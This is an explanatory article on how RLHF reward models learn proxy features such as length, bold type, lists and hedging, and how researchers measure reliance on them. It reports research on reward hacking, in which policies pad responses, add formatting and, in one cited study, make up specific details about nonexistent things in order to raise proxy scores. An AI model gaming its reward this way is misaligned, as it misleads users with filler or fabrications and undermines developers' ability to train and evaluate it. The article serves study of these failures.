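# Proxy features in reward models and the representation of human evaluative judgements

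## How a reward model is trained and what it learns to predict

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's response to it and returns a single number. Developers train it on human choices between responses, so that the responses people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. They then use the score to train a language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and early versions of ChatGPT and Claude relied on it.

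Developers train reward models on human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this preference data a "proxy signal". Each choice shows only which response a person preferred, so the model has to learn which features distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. It often learns to score length, formatting or a confident tone, which are correlated with quality but are not the same as quality. Engineers have measured this in some detail, but it is also a philosophical question whether such a model misrepresents what is good or accurately represents something else.

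### One prompt and two responses

In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert gives a typical example. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than longer ones. Response B attributes the colour to how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff" and adds that it is basically just physics. A human rater comparing the two picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the label marking A as the choice make up one preference pair.

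*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a different contractor would have made the opposite choice more than a quarter of the time.

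The reward model starts as a language model, whose last layer converts the network's internal state into a prediction of the next word. Developers replace that layer with a small one that converts the state at the end of the response into a single number, the score. The score can therefore depend on anything the network learned about text in its earlier training, including spelling, subject matter, register, and quite possibly whether the physics in a response is correct.

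To connect scores with choices, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If the Rayleigh answer scores 2.0 and the other answer scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the probability that a rater picks the Rayleigh answer is 0.73. A difference of 3 would make it 0.95.

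Training also needs a measure of how badly a prediction fared. The usual one, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the choice that the rater recorded:

loss = −log P(recorded choice)

With scores of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the label is for A. If the label is for B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. For each pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two scores has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, so more surprising labels have a larger effect. In this example, the magnitude is 0.27 for a label for A, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for a label for B, which narrows it.

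Suppose that 100 raters judge the sky pair, and 73 pick A. At a gap of 1.0 the pushes cancel, since 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73, and the scores stop moving. So the gap settles where the formula gives the proportion of raters who chose each response. This gap is the log odds of the choice. Real datasets seldom have a hundred labels for one pair. They have many different pairs with one or a few labels each, so the pushes balance across pairs that the network treats as alike, and much of the trouble with reward models starts with which pairs it treats this way.

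### What the comparisons settle and what they leave open

A reward model learns to predict choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define the target of these predictions without assuming that responses have a true quality for the scores to recover. Their target is the probability, for a given prompt and pair of responses, that one response is marked as preferred in the data. They prove that minimising the loss finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to this target.

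In the simple case where the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources, a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among the chosen responses and its frequency among the rejected ones. A response twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected scores log 2, or about 0.69. This ratio does not depend on why raters chose the response.

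Other accounts assume that a true reward exists. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimate converges to this reward apart from an added constant. The proof depends on the premise that a single real-valued quantity underlies the choices. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this premise requires that preferences be transitive, that one number determine them, and that it make no difference which rater did the comparing. These conditions often fail in practice.

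If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 60 to 40, no three scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the model predicts an even split for every pair. If half the raters love terse answers and half detest them, terse and longer answers again get equal scores, as they would if no rater cared about length. Pukdee and colleagues built an artificial dataset that violates the formula in this general way. Even after 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 0.066 on average, against 0.028 for data that fit the formula. More data brought the scores closer to the best fit the formula allows, but that fit still misrepresented the raters' preferences.

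Even where the formula holds, it depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 for the sky answers predict the same choices as 2.0 and 1.0, and so do −5 and −6. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that the added constant can also differ from one prompt to the next, because raters compare responses to the same prompt and so the constant cancels. The book concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device." A score has no natural zero, and a negative score does not mean a bad response. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention before the reinforcement learning stage, shifting all their scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged 0.

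A trained reward model can score both a poem and a recipe, but the difference between the scores means little unless the training data link the two. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that score comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. Pukdee and colleagues saw a related effect on real data. They fitted the same kind of scoring layer to each of four public preference datasets and tested every layer on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback, using labels from another reward model. The layer fitted to UltraFeedback agreed with those labels on 82% of the test pairs, compared with 74% for a layer fitted to a dataset that emphasizes safety. These figures show how well scores carry over between datasets, but they are little evidence of quality.

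### Choosing and training with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model. Developers can also train the language model on the highest-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling, which typically uses 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

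The lack of a fixed zero doesn't affect the selection when only responses to the same prompt are compared. It does matter in a variant Lambert also describes, which pools the scores from all prompts and keeps the highest overall. In his example with five prompts, one prompt supplies two of the five selected responses and another supplies none. Adding 1 to every score for the prompt that supplied none would move its four responses into the top four places without changing any prediction about raters' choices, so the preference data cannot determine which selection is right.

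Reinforcement learning uses the score more heavily. The policy, the language model in training, writes a response to a prompt, receives the score as its reward, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Left at that, it could drift towards any text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. The policy maximises the average of

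r(response) − β × log(policy's probability of the response / starting model's probability of it)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that the policy has become ten times as likely to produce as the starting model loses 2.3 × β. A constant added to all scores for a prompt again makes no difference, since the policy collects it whatever it writes.

Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to curb over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the score after it stops being a good guide to quality. Their raters had mostly compared responses from models close to the starting one, so the penalty also kept the policy's output close to the kind of text they had judged. The method became well known for its results, in which contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

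By 2026, developers use learned reward models alongside other sources of reward. Where a program can check the answer, as with a mathematical result or code that must pass tests, developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, says the field uses preferences when there is no right answer, as in a choice between two poems about an optimistic goldfish. AI systems also supply many of the labels. A developer can prompt a language model to compare two responses, without a separate reward model. Lambert reports that such judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models, but they are cheaper to set up and widely used. If a developer trains a reward model on a judge's verdicts, it learns to predict the judge's choices, and any link to human choices depends on how well the judge matches people.

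### What raters judge and what a network can register

A rater who picks the Rayleigh answer because it is clearer makes an evaluative judgement, a verdict that one response is better than another. Being clear, helpful, kind or good are evaluative properties, because saying that a response has one of them appraises it. A person can check non-evaluative features without any opinion about which answer is better. For example, the Rayleigh answer has 23 words and the other has 19, and one contains the word "wavelengths" and the other the word "stuff". The same paragraph may be both "long" and "long-winded", but calling it "long-winded" also criticises it.

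A non-evaluative feature can still be part of what makes a response good. One of Lambert's prompts asks for a description of the ocean in all lowercase. Leaving out capitals is part of answering that prompt well, and a few lines of code can check for it. In the answer about the sky, the same feature would be a quirk. Truth is a harder case because whether air scatters blue light more than red is a matter of physics and involves no appraisal, yet raters have good reason to count a true explanation in an answer's favour.

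The label records very little of this. Some interfaces let raters record how much better one response is, but developers usually reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The sky pair is equally consistent with a preference for clear explanations, for technical vocabulary, or for four extra words.

The labels also do not always reflect what the people in charge cared about most. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness in training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because they cared more about those. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) treats reward models as a target for optimisation "rather than an accurate representation of human values." That caution is sensible, but it does not establish how far a particular reward model's scores misstate what its raters value.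 Researchers can investigate this experimentally, for example by changing the length of a response, holding the rest as fixed as they can, and comparing the effect on the score with the effect on raters.

Suppose the experiments showed that a reward model's scores tracked only word count, with longer answers scoring higher. The model would rank the 23-word Rayleigh answer above the 19-word answer, and a rambling 200-word answer above both. Raters would call that ranking bad. It is less clear that the model would be wrong about value, because its scores would track word count correctly. To be wrong about clarity or helpfulness, the network may need a state that represents clarity or helpfulness, and determining whether it has one requires a theory of representation.

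## When a feature stands in for quality

A reward model that scored only word count would probably rank many pairs correctly besides the two sky answers, because people who know more about a subject often have more to write about it. In such cases length correlates with quality but doesn't make the answer good, and a reward model can come to depend on length even if no rater cared about it.

### Part of quality, a sign of it, or neither

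Some features are part of what makes a response good, such as lowercase when the prompt asks for it. Others are only signs of quality. For example, careful answers include a list of references more often than careless ones do, but adding a list to a careless answer doesn't improve it. Still others have no bearing on quality for someone who already knows the rest of the response.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define this lack of bearing exactly. Their definition uses the true reward, which is the quality that developers want and cannot observe directly, and a chosen list of features. It also uses an audit distribution, the fixed set of responses on which someone tests the reward model. A feature is "spurious" on that distribution if

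E[true reward | prompt, all features] = E[true reward | prompt, all features except this one]

where E[ … | … ] is the expected value given what follows the bar. In other words, someone who knows the prompt and every other feature on the list would not change their estimate of the true reward on learning this one. Lamparth and colleagues call all other features "structurally relevant".

Whether a sign of quality counts as relevant or spurious can depend on whether the list of features includes what it is a sign of. If the list contains only length and the number of headings, length will probably count as relevant, because longer answers tend to cover more ground. If someone adds coverage to the list, length may become spurious. Lamparth and colleagues treat length as partly informative, with a direct contribution through comprehensiveness and indirect links through hedging and flattery, so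 their definition generally classes it as relevant. They also give a causal definition, in which a spurious feature affects the true reward only through other features, but preference data alone cannot fully determine which features are spurious in this sense.

The definition also requires responses that differ in only one feature. Without them, that feature would trivially count as spurious because the other features would determine it. Ordinary text doesn't always meet this condition. For example, a three-word answer has little room for exclamation marks, so their number can't vary freely while the length stays fixed.

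A proxy feature is a feature that a reward model uses to score responses because it correlates with quality in the training data, even though it does not itself make a response good. A reference list that predicts quality is not a proxy feature if it has no effect on the score. When a prompt asks for lowercase text, lowercase is not a proxy feature even if it strongly affects the score, because following the prompt is part of what makes the response good.

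### Why a good predictor uses signs

Reward models learn proxy features because signs of quality make their predictions more accurate. A small example shows how this works. Let q be the quality of a response and L its length, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the correlation between them be 0.5. The model cannot observe q. It has only a noisy reading of it, s = q + noise, where the noise has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to quality or length. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the model predicts quality itself and not raters' choices. The linear prediction with the smallest average squared error is then

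predicted q = 0.43s + 0.29L

Its average squared error is 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the best prediction from s alone. Length improves the prediction because s is unreliable.

If the noise has variance v, the best weights are 0.75 / (0.75 + v) for s and 0.5v / (0.75 + v) for length. With no noise, s equals q, so s gets a weight of 1 and length gets 0. With a variance of 3, the weights are 0.2 for s and 0.4 for length, so the model depends more on length than on s, its noisy measure of quality.

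Suppose a writer pads a response with filler until it is two standard deviations longer. The filler changes neither q nor s, but the score rises by 2 × 0.286, or 0.57. The writer would have to raise quality by 1.33 standard deviations to gain as much.

More training data would not help, because an unlimited sample would give these same weights. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that extra data cannot remove a spurious correlation, and they think a more complex model cannot either. That is plausible for the case they model, in which raters favour a feature such as length and the labels carry this bias. In the example above, however, the labels are fair, and a model that could measure quality more accurately would give length less weight.

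### What happens when a policy produces the sign

The model in the example gives good estimates on responses like those in its training data. Responses that score 1 have an average quality of 1, so choosing the highest-scoring response from several improves quality. But padding a response that scored 1 raises its score to 1.57 and leaves its expected quality at 1.

Filler can raise the score even when it makes a response worse. Suppose each standard deviation of filler lowers quality by an amount c, because readers have to search for the answer. The score then changes by 0.29 − 0.43c on average, so it rises whenever c is below 0.67. A policy trained on this score could keep adding filler while its responses got worse.

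Length also becomes less informative about quality. If a policy adds filler in amounts that are unrelated to quality and have a variance of 3, the correlation between length and quality falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The best weight for length is then 0.06, but the reward model still uses 0.29 because nobody has retrained it.

In this way, a reward model that was as accurate as possible when training began can still lead to over-optimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

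Gao and colleagues (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy models on its choices, so they could compare the proxy's score with the gold score at every stage of optimisation. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the log ratio in the training penalty described earlier. The gold score first rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain took four times the divergence, and then it fell. Larger proxies and more training data reduced this overoptimisation, as Coste and colleagues (2023) note in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

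A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to over-optimise faster.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the policy is allowed. Under this law, collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful divergence by only about 2.3 units (the natural logarithm of 10). They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

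Other studies examine which proxy errors cause harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy need not make performance rise and then fall. For example, a proxy that is off by the same constant for every response does no harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a proxy that reverses the order of the best responses with one that reverses the order of the worst. When the errors are among the best responses, performance can look acceptable after a little optimisation, but it collapses as the policy moves further from its starting point.

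Errors on rare responses can matter for the same reason. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a hypothetical model with three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49% each, with acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4. The reward is a weighted sum of acceptability (60%) and a spurious score (40%). On ordinary samples, higher reward goes with higher acceptability, because the better of the two common outputs also gets the higher reward. But if the rare output's spurious score is more than 0.75 above that of the best output, it gets the highest reward, and strong optimisation will make it common.

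Optimising a proxy can lower the true reward even when the two remain highly correlated after training. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found this in simulated environments, including traffic control, where the correlation was lower for trained agents than for early ones but still high. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and they count optimisation as reward hacking only when it leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. By this standard, padding that does not lower the true reward is not reward hacking, though it wastes the reader's time and makes the score misleading.

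Language models can produce signs of quality that are more troublesome than length. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by gains in the scores of two gold models, which levelled off. One of their proxies rewarded confident, specific statements, and in 97% to 100% of test cases, policies trained on it made up details about things that don't exist. Specific detail is often a sign of knowledge in ordinary writing, but these policies had learned to produce it without having the knowledge.

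The experiments with gold models share a weakness, because the gold score is itself the output of a reward model. If the gold model also favours long answers, padding will look like better quality, and the measured gap will be too small.

### Telling reliance from correlation

Reliance is the degree to which changing a feature, with the rest held fixed, changes the score. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses measures correlation instead. In the example with q and L, a model that scores q perfectly and gives length no weight will still give longer responses higher scores, by 0.5 on average for each standard deviation of length. The model that uses the noisy reading and gives length a weight of 0.29 shows exactly the same difference, so the comparison can't be used to determine which model relies on length.

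The perfect model meets the condition that *Beyond Reward Hacking* calls counterfactual invariance, since its score would stay the same if the response were longer or shorter. Testing this on a real reward model requires pairs of responses that differ only in length. Such pairs are hard to make because a language model asked to rewrite a response tends to change other things as well.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for these side effects by rewriting each response twice. To measure reliance on positive sentiment, for example, they ask a language model to make a positive review negative and change nothing else, then to make the negative version positive again. For reviews that start out negative, they make the positive version first. The estimate is the score of the positive rewrite minus the score of the negative one, averaged over many responses. Because this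 compares two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, both texts should carry similar side effects.

In one test, Reber and colleagues used a feature that should make no difference, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, so that the feature coincided with a real flaw. When the language model rewrote one of these reviews to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos unasked, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the typos, and it also scored −5.6, so the RATE estimate for this review is 0. Across the dataset, the RATE estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimates from simple averages and single rewrites fell further below zero.

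The side effects cancel under two assumptions. First, they must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, the language model must fix typos as readily when it makes a review positive as when it makes one negative. Second, their effect on the score must add to that of the target feature without interacting with it. Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives unbiased estimates under these assumptions. When they applied it to leading reward models, they found much smaller effects of length than simple averages had suggested.

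The assumption about interactions can fail. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured reliance on formatting by deleting it and keeping every other character. Deleting headers and bold type lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting all of them together lowered it by 0.485, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. If a rewriter that should only remove headers also removes some lists, the error will not simply cancel. Deletion avoids this problem only for features that can be removed without changing anything else, which rules out length.

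Correlation still helps predict what a policy will do. Wang and colleagues show that when developers change a reward model, each feature of the policy's responses should at first move in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, among responses to the same prompt. In 54 training runs, this forecast got the direction right in all 20 cases where it gave the same direction for every starting policy, and it explained 82% of the change. A forecast based on the deletion effects explained 50%, and most of the difference was due to length. Like the original correlation, growth in length during training doesn't prove that the reward model relies on length, because the features it does reward may be more common in long responses.

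### Exhaustive answers, recipes and hedges

Suppose a prompt asks for every country that borders Germany. There are nine, and an answer that names all nine will be longer than one that names four. The longer answer is better because it is complete. Adding a paragraph about the history of borders would make it longer but no more complete, so length here is only a sign of quality. A reward model that gave credit for each correct country would score the longer list higher without relying on length. A model that gave credit for words would also rank the two lists correctly, but it could score four countries plus the history paragraph above a plain list of nine.

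Adding numbers to the steps of a recipe makes it easier to follow, because a cook who looks up from the pan can find the right place again. Padding a response, by contrast, does nothing to produce coverage. If ease of use is the real good and numbering only a means to it, then the causal version of Lamparth and colleagues' definition would make numbering spurious once ease of use is on the list, just as length is spurious once coverage is. Changing the feature and checking whether the response gets better distinguishes numbering from padding, but a definition based only on what predicts the true reward does not.

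The same numbering can be useless elsewhere. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about the benefits of exercise rewritten as a numbered list of three. The numbers add little because the order of the benefits doesn't matter. In an argument that depends on connected prose, numbering could do harm. Whether numbering is a proxy feature therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. An average over all prompts can hide this. If numbering deserves half a point more in recipes and half a point less in essays, a model that gets both right will show an average effect of zero on an even mixture of the two.

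Hedging is harder to classify. If someone asks whether it will rain in Bergen a month from today, "it may well rain" is a better answer than "it will rain", because nobody knows. If they ask for the boiling point of water at sea level, the same caution would be a fault. A good answer to either question is as confident as the evidence warrants, so neither hedging nor confidence is good in itself. A confident tone can still be a useful sign of knowledge if the people who wrote the training responses were usually confident only when they knew the answer.

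Reliance on hedging is also difficult to measure, because removing a hedge changes what the response claims. A dry day makes "it will rain" false, but not "it may well rain". Removing hedges also tends to shorten a response, and adding them tends to lengthen it. Because this side effect depends on the direction of the rewrite, it will not cancel in RATE. If the score falls after a rewrite removes hedges, the cause could be the lost caution, the stronger claim or the shorter length.

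## Evidence that reward models score by length, format and wording

### Length in the early experiments

By 2020, researchers had noticed that language models write longer responses after reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced the increase mainly to the reward models, whereas most researchers had attributed it to the training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

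"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" reports experiments with reward models trained on three preference datasets, each used to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. The WebGPT dataset contains human choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has synthetic labels, because a language model wrote both responses and was instructed to make one worse. Training increased the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

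To find out how much of the rise in reward went with this growth, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bin. Their measure of the gain that length does not explain is

non-length gain = Σ w(b) × (average score in bin b after training − average score in bin b before)

where w(b) is the share of all responses that fall in bin b. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 in total, and the non-length gain was 0.02, or about 2% of it. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where responses were already close to the maximum length before training and had little room to grow.

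The WebGPT figure rests on few comparisons because hardly any responses from before training were as long as those from after it. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share of the gain not attributed to length rose to 15%, though the total gain was only 0.20. Binning by length also can't separate length from whatever comes with it, so if longer responses contained more useful information, any gain from that information would be attributed to length.

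In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues dropped the reward model and used a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

On WebGPT, the length reward had a target of 156 tokens, so a 156-token response earned 1 and a 78-token response earned 0.5, whatever its content. Language models standing in for human raters preferred the responses of the policy trained on this length reward to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward model. The length reward and the learned reward model produced win rates of 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

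The simulated raters may have favoured length, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer text than training on the formula did (141 tokens against 118), but won only 48% of the time. Training for length must have changed the responses in other ways. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the starting model prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to make its responses more descriptive to make them longer. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%. Whatever the explanation, a higher win rate after training is weak evidence that a reward model measures anything beyond length.

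Labellers preferred the longer response in only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Its accuracy on new pairs was 61.5%, about six points better than always picking the longer response. It gave both responses in most training pairs nearly the same score. When the scores were very different, the longer response usually had the higher one, even when labellers had preferred the shorter one.

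This resembles the earlier example in which a model put more weight on length because its measure of quality was noisy. RLCD fits that pattern less well, because its reward model was 80% accurate but its scores still had a correlation of 0.67 with length. The correlation was 0.62 after the researchers balanced the training data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often.

### Bold type, lists and emojis

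Formatting is about as easy to count as words. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures paragraphs by counting line breaks and bold type by counting double asterisks. Counts alone give only correlations, so Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, made pairs of responses that differed in a single feature. They collected responses from several open language models, picked those that used the feature, and removed it. They made 200 pairs for each feature and recorded how often the model being tested favoured the version that still had it, counting a tie as half a win. With 200 pairs, a model with no preference should score near 50%, usually between 43% and 57%.

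FsfairX, an open reward model of the kind described in the first section, favoured bold type in 95.5% of pairs, lists in 68.5%, links in 64.5% and emojis in only 15%. Zhang and colleagues don't list the emoji result as a bias, but by their own standard it is a strong bias against emojis. ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of a response separately before combining them, favoured bold type in 98% of pairs and links in 27%, with no clear preference about lists or emojis. GPT-4 Turbo, which they prompted to judge responses, favoured all six tested features, in 76% to 90% of pairs. A preference for bold type was therefore common, but preferences about emojis and links varied between models, even in direction.

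These pairs are evidence of reliance, at least for bold type, which can be removed without changing a word. Removing a link, however, may also remove information. The percentages don't measure the size of the effect. If a reward model added 0.01 to the score of every response with bold type, it would favour the bold version in 100% of these pairs, but the bonus would almost never outweigh a difference in content. The deletion test described earlier does measure the size of the effect.

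Zhang and colleagues then tested how much biased data it takes to produce such a preference. They removed all examples with bold type or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It favoured lists in 51% of test pairs. Next they added pairs that were identical except for a list, always labelling the response with the list as chosen. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. Adding pairs with bold type at the same 0.7% share raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

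So few examples are probably enough because only the list can explain the label in such a pair. In an ordinary pair, training spreads its adjustments over many differences between the responses, but here it can reduce the loss only by raising the score for lists. The starting figure of 57.5% for bold type is odd, since the training data contained no bold type. It is only just outside the range expected by chance, but the reward model could also have inherited a preference for bold type from the language model it was built on.

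Zhang and colleagues also used these reward models to train policies, mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. Each pair consisted of the best and worst of five responses to a prompt, as ranked by the reward model. The policies used more bold type and lists after training, even with the reward model that had seen no examples of either. The increase was larger when the policy wrote new responses between rounds of training and the reward model scored those as well. With this method, one round on 20,000 prompts had about the same effect as training on 60,000 prompts with responses collected in advance. The researchers' explanation is that a policy can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

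### Long right answers and short wrong ones

Lamparth and colleagues cite reports from 2020 to 2026 of a correlation between length and reward. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which policies wrote longer responses even though their reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a judge to check. Of the rubric weight, 90.2% was on criteria that a response could meet by including something, and longer responses met more of these criteria. Policies can therefore learn to write longer responses without a reward model trained on preferences.

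The direction of the preference is less settled than it was in 2023. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. OpenAssistant built the oldest on the language model DeBERTa and released it in 2023. Of the four newer models, one came from AllenAI and three from the Skywork family, including one that led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

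For each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, Fein and colleagues had a language model write a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. The language model then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, to an average of 477 words. The first two columns of figures below give the percentage of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives the rank correlation between score and length on the varied responses in RewardBench 2.

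| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones when they were about equally long. Its 83.7% result almost certainly comes from a preference for long text rather than skill at mathematics. The newer models did worse when the correct solution was long. The AllenAI model scored a wrong solution above the correct one on 19% of problems when the correct one was short and on 44% when it was long, so the extra length made a correct ranking incorrect on at least a quarter of the problems. All four newer models still ranked the long correct solution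 first more than half the time. Fein and colleagues attribute the change to developers' efforts to remove the old preference for long responses, efforts that seem to have gone too far.

Part of the drop may have another cause. The rewriter was a fairly small language model told to make the solution at least two to three times longer, and it may have introduced mistakes or confusion along with the extra words. Rewriting the long solutions back to their original length, as Reber and colleagues do, would help separate the effect of length from the effect of rewriting. Fein and colleagues also didn't include long incorrect solutions, so their test can't show whether the newer models lower their scores as much for length when the answer is wrong.

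The last column of the table shows that the correlation between length and score can be misleading. All four newer models gave higher scores to longer RewardBench 2 responses on average, yet lengthening a correct solution made them less likely to choose it. RewardBench 2 covers many subjects, and its longer responses may simply be better. Even on mathematics problems, the correlation does not reveal this effect. It was between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models among 64 ordinary responses to the same GSM8K question.

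The correlation between length and score also depends on whether researchers pool responses to different prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation across the five models was 0.32 with all responses pooled and 0.10 among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts call for longer responses than others, and scores for different prompts have no common zero, so the pooled figure includes differences that are irrelevant to choosing between responses to the same prompt. The smaller, same-prompt correlation is the one that affects a policy or best-of-n selection.

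Real preference pairs avoid the problems of rewriting. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes 1,000 pairs from a public collection of human choices in which the rater rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies heavily on length or formatting will do badly on these pairs. Even an unbiased model will make some mistakes, because selecting pairs by their outcome also picks up cases where most people would have chosen the other response.

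### Hedges, suggestions and the order of options

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models respond to hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer. On four sets of questions, they measured how often each model scored the right answer above a wrong one. Hedging the right answer lowered this accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. (The paper writes "22.6%", but its figures for individual models are in points and average to the same number.) The drop was 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer ones. On the mathematics questions, every model scored the hedged right answer above the unhedged wrong one less than half the time.

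Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, since a plain right answer is more useful than a hedged one, but a good reward model would penalise hedging less when the answer is doubtful. There was little sign of this on the mathematics questions, where the four newer models scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version more than 99% of the time, whether or not they could identify the right answer. The AllenAI model was an exception on one of the other sets, where it scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones in 63% of cases.

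Fein and colleagues also added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. A reward model with well-calibrated preferences would favour high confidence on the questions it could answer and low confidence on the others. The correlation between the favoured label and the model's success on the question ranged from almost zero for the DeBERTa model to 0.35 for the best of the newer models.

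Adding the hedge doesn't change the answer, so this is a cleaner test than a free rewrite. But it does make the response longer, from four words in "The answer is 42" to 11 in the hedged version. A bias against long responses could therefore explain some of the drop in the newer models' scores. It can't explain the drop in the DeBERTa model's score, because that model gives long responses higher scores.

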